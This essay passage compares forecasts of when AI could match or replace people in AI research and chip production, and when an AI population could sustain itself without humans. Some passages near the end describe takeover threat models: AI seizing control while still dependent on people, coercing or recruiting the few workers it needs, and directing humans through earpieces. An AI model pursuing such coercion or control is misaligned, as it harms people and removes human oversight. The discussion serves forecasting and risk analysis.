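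Parity doesn't depend on how well people and AI work together. Removing the AI reduces output more than removing the people whenever the AI alone would produce more (A) than the people alone (P). The date of parity therefore depends heavily on which tools people would keep. If the growers lost their pumps and heating along with the AI and could produce only 5,000 tonnes, the sector would be past parity once the AI alone could produce 6,000. Redwood Research avoids this problem by comparing the loss of all the workers with a return to the AI of 2020, which leaves people their other tools.

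People can still be very important at parity, since the tomato sector would lose 65 percent of its output without them. In January 2026 Cotra had used a different threshold for AI research, which she called full automation, where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that she expects the two milestones at similar times. In the tomato sector they are far apart, because full automation would require the AI alone to produce more than 150,000 of the 200,000 tonnes, over twice what it could produce alone at parity. The two would arrive at similar times only if AI improved very quickly after parity, as Cotra expects in AI research.

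Supremacy makes sense only if one counts the resources people use, such as wages, time or food. A person who copies every move from a chess engine plays as well as the engine, so removing that person would not otherwise improve the results. Cotra therefore imagines somebody trying to win as many games as possible per dollar. Some sectors may never reach supremacy, however good the machines become, because customers at a football match or a funeral may want people there.

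### Forecasts for AI research and AI production

Cotra thinks two sectors, AI research and AI production, will set the pace for the others. AI production covers chips, the factories that make them (fabs), the equipment in those factories, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI.

When she described the milestones, she thought AI agents left to do all the research would probably get stuck within weeks. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it already had. She thought parity might take another couple of years. Supremacy might take only one more, because at parity AI would add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands now working on AI. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data, so the main work left in automating AI production would be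 building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

Redwood Research gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The Redwood researcher's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, though his second milestone also requires parity at winning wars.

Subtracting one median date from another exaggerates how long the step between them will probably take, because a few scenarios in which each step takes decades push the later median out further than the earlier one. The Redwood researcher's median date for AI that beats the best human experts in every important field of research is about three and a half years after his median date for research parity. But if parity comes before 2035, his median for the time between the two is about a year and three-quarters.

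These forecasts rest on judgment, and Cotra has checked some of her simpler ones. In January 2026 she published ten predictions on Planned Obsolescence about tasks AI might manage by the end of the year, such as solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In August she judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Several systems had earned full marks at the Olympiad, but she knew of none that had organised a wedding for 100 guests.

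She didn't think this success should automatically raise her estimates for more extreme milestones, such as near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, which she had given a 10 percent chance. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Her caution seems right, because running a sector without people is more like organising the wedding than solving the Olympiad problem.

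Other forecasters apply the same kind of comparison to a single occupation. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

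### An AI population that needs no people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more complete form of independence, in which an AI population, together with its chips, power stations and robots, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. Human civilisation already meets the equivalent standard, since people could carry on without AI.

The AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips they run on. Planned Obsolescence explains that, to keep growing, they might have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Eventually they would have to find new materials and sources of energy, and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

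This is a much higher standard than adequacy. Suppose the population runs on a million chips and a fifth of them wear out each year. It needs 200,000 new chips a year to stay the same size. If it can make only 10,000, AI production has passed adequacy, but the population will shrink towards 50,000 chips, where yearly losses would equal production. It would probably shrink further, because fewer chips could run fewer workers to make new ones.

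Ability alone isn't enough for self-sufficiency. If only people had been running the power stations, a very capable AI might be unable to build robots quickly enough to keep the electricity on. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do it, and thinks that anyone who expects a longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

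She is interested in self-sufficiency because of the risk that AI systems might take over the world. Systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon fail too. But she warns that AI might seize control while it still depended on people for physical work, so this dependence doesn't guarantee safety.

### Cotra and Lee on chips, robots and supply chains

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. His median is fifty years.

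One of Lee's reasons is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but haven't written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because fabs can't keep up with demand for AI chips and automating the work would be profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at reading the textbooks and learning the rest by trial and error. Lee suspects fabs have already automated most of their routine work and need people mainly to fix unexpected problems. His example is a strong argument against assuming intelligence can quickly replace experience.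 But it concerns a sudden loss, and AI that had worked beside the engineers for ten years would start with much more than textbooks.

They also disagree about whether software or hardware is the main problem with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects it is the software, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks robot hands are far worse than human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force. He also doubts that robots will soon be cheap, durable and easy to repair. Six years before the debate, he had written that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked and their maker grew, but they still hadn't spread everywhere.

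The date depends heavily on how many robots are needed. Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, factories would have made about 5 million robots after nine years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion. If each robot wore out after a week, though, having 5 million working at once would take about sixteen years of doubling instead of nine.

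Humanoid robot production may not keep doubling either. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* explains that fast growth is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and that most current buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. It still counts the trend as some evidence that fast growth will continue, because humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage.

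Anthropic's estimate that affordable robots might take 40 years to cover a tenth of job tasks seems to support Lee, but it assumes that robots must compete with human wages. If everyone had died, there would be no wages. But the robots would have to be in place before then, and companies might not buy them while people were cheaper.

Supply chains are the hardest part of Lee's case to answer. He expects companies to use specialised machines for 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining work would be scattered around the world, in mines, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces. If the AI needed a mineral from Chile, somebody would have to be at the mine that produces it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned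 coding, conversation and essay writing together.

Both think AI could direct people long before it could do without them. Lee imagines workers wearing cameras and earpieces who carry out an AI's instructions, and thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra would therefore like researchers to map the whole AI production process and track how many people it needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. This number could fall gradually and would be useful long before it reached zero. A fall from ten million to one million would show how quickly automation was spreading. If only a few hundred people were necessary, an AI system might be able to coerce or recruit all of them.

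### Total research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares all the AI systems doing research with all human researchers. It measures AI research effort by the number of people working remotely it would take to contribute as much. AI reaches parity when it adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would.

They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying these trends, they estimate that the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent. They say that total AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort.

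At these rates, AI would go from doing a negligible share of research to doing nearly all of it within about three years. The table sets human effort to 100 at parity and assumes 5 percent growth in human effort.

| Time | Human effort | AI effort | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before parity | 91 | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| One year before | 95 | 4 | 4% |
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| One year after | 105 | 2,500 | 96% |

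Bostrom's picture of a train that rushes through Humanville Station fits total research effort better than it fits chess. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth in AI research effort to slow as companies reach limits on power and other resources. But even if it grew tenfold a year, AI's share of the total would rise from 9 percent to 90 percent in the two years around parity with humans.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the fall in costs by comparing models with similar scores on the academic exam MMLU. The price of running such a model fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in under three years. But the cost of passing an exam may fall faster than the cost of doing a research project. They also assume that research keeps a constant share of computing power and that companies use all the extra computing power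 to run more copies.

Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that 25 times as many copies do the work of 25 times as many people, though they accept that others may disagree. If the copies make the same mistakes or wait for the same experiments, the true figure could be far lower. They think it is more likely to be higher, because companies could run smarter models instead of more copies, and the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. Without measurements of what large groups of AI researchers achieve, it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

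MacAskill and Moorhouse also define parity differently from Cotra. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, and AI speeds up its work as much as hiring another 1,000 would. The laboratory has reached parity by their definition. But if the AI would get stuck within weeks without those researchers, the laboratory hasn't even reached what Cotra calls adequacy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that parity would lead to a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times faster. People would walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

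A year of civilisation's past progress could serve as a unit for measuring AI even after people and companies stopped being useful comparisons. But there is no agreed way to add up progress in medicine, weapons and philosophy. Progress would also be uneven, since AI could speed up mathematics far more than drug development, which has to wait for clinical trials.

### Whether ability belongs to minds or to economies

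*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could quickly improve itself and overtake everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these inventions didn't make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands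 of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains had "taken over" where Engelbart failed to, partly because of recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. A better mouse saves its designers a little time but doesn't make them cleverer, whereas an AI that improved its own design could be better at making the next improvement. Hanson didn't see why AI systems would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

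Neither example settles the question. Engelbart's example is a single case, and his tools never did the research themselves. The success of human brains is ambiguous evidence because people also had language and culture, and there is no historical case of those brains without them. Lee's example of the fabs supports Hanson, since even clever newcomers would lack the small insights of the people who had left. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Kasparov's victory over the World as an example of greater ability outweighing numbers.

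Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views become harder to separate if AI runs as millions of copies, because the copies could provide both the improving minds that Yudkowsky imagined and the large community of builders and users that Hanson thought necessary. If Hanson is right, testing an AI against the best scientist is a poor guide to what it could achieve alone, and counting the people and factories it still needs is more informative.

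### Objections to the removal test

Small trials could test how much people and AI depend on each other, though dismissing every farmer or chip engineer would be unrealistic. An AI company could take AI tools away from a few teams for a month, or give a group of agents a budget and a research goal but no human help. These trials would probably understate the dependence in both directions, because the teams could still use ideas that other teams had developed with AI, and the agents would still run on computers that people maintained.

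The result would also depend on how long the trial lasted. Agents might do well for two weeks by following existing plans and then get stuck, while people who lost their AI might do badly at first and then adapt. A claim that a sector has reached parity therefore needs to specify the period it covers.

Researchers can also estimate progress without removing anyone. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one on a scale from 0 to 5. This is practical, but an average of the ratings can hide total dependence on people. If AI could do every task except one, and the other tasks couldn't continue without that one, removing the people would still eventually stop all the research.

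Another objection, which Cotra accepts, is that adequacy may go unnoticed. No company would hand its research to AI that could barely make progress, so nobody would discover that the AI could make any. This makes adequacy a poor warning sign unless somebody runs trials. Parity should be easier to notice, because companies will watch closely as AI becomes more valuable to them. But their hiring decisions alone won't reveal it. A company may stop recruiting because one more engineer would add little, even though losing all its engineers would be a disaster.

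One could also object that AI trained on human writing isn't a separate civilisation, so removing people wouldn't remove their contribution. Cotra seems comfortable with this, since she calls the AI systems "our silicon descendants". Her milestones concern whether machines can keep working without people, not who deserves the credit. Living people depend on their predecessors too, but they can still farm even if others bred their wheat long ago.

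The objection is stronger if AI needs a continuing supply of new human ideas. An AI population might then run for years on what it had inherited but fail when it faced a new problem. It wouldn't be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition, which requires it to keep growing after the old sources of power and materials become unsustainable. To do that, it would have to make scientific discoveries that people hadn't made.
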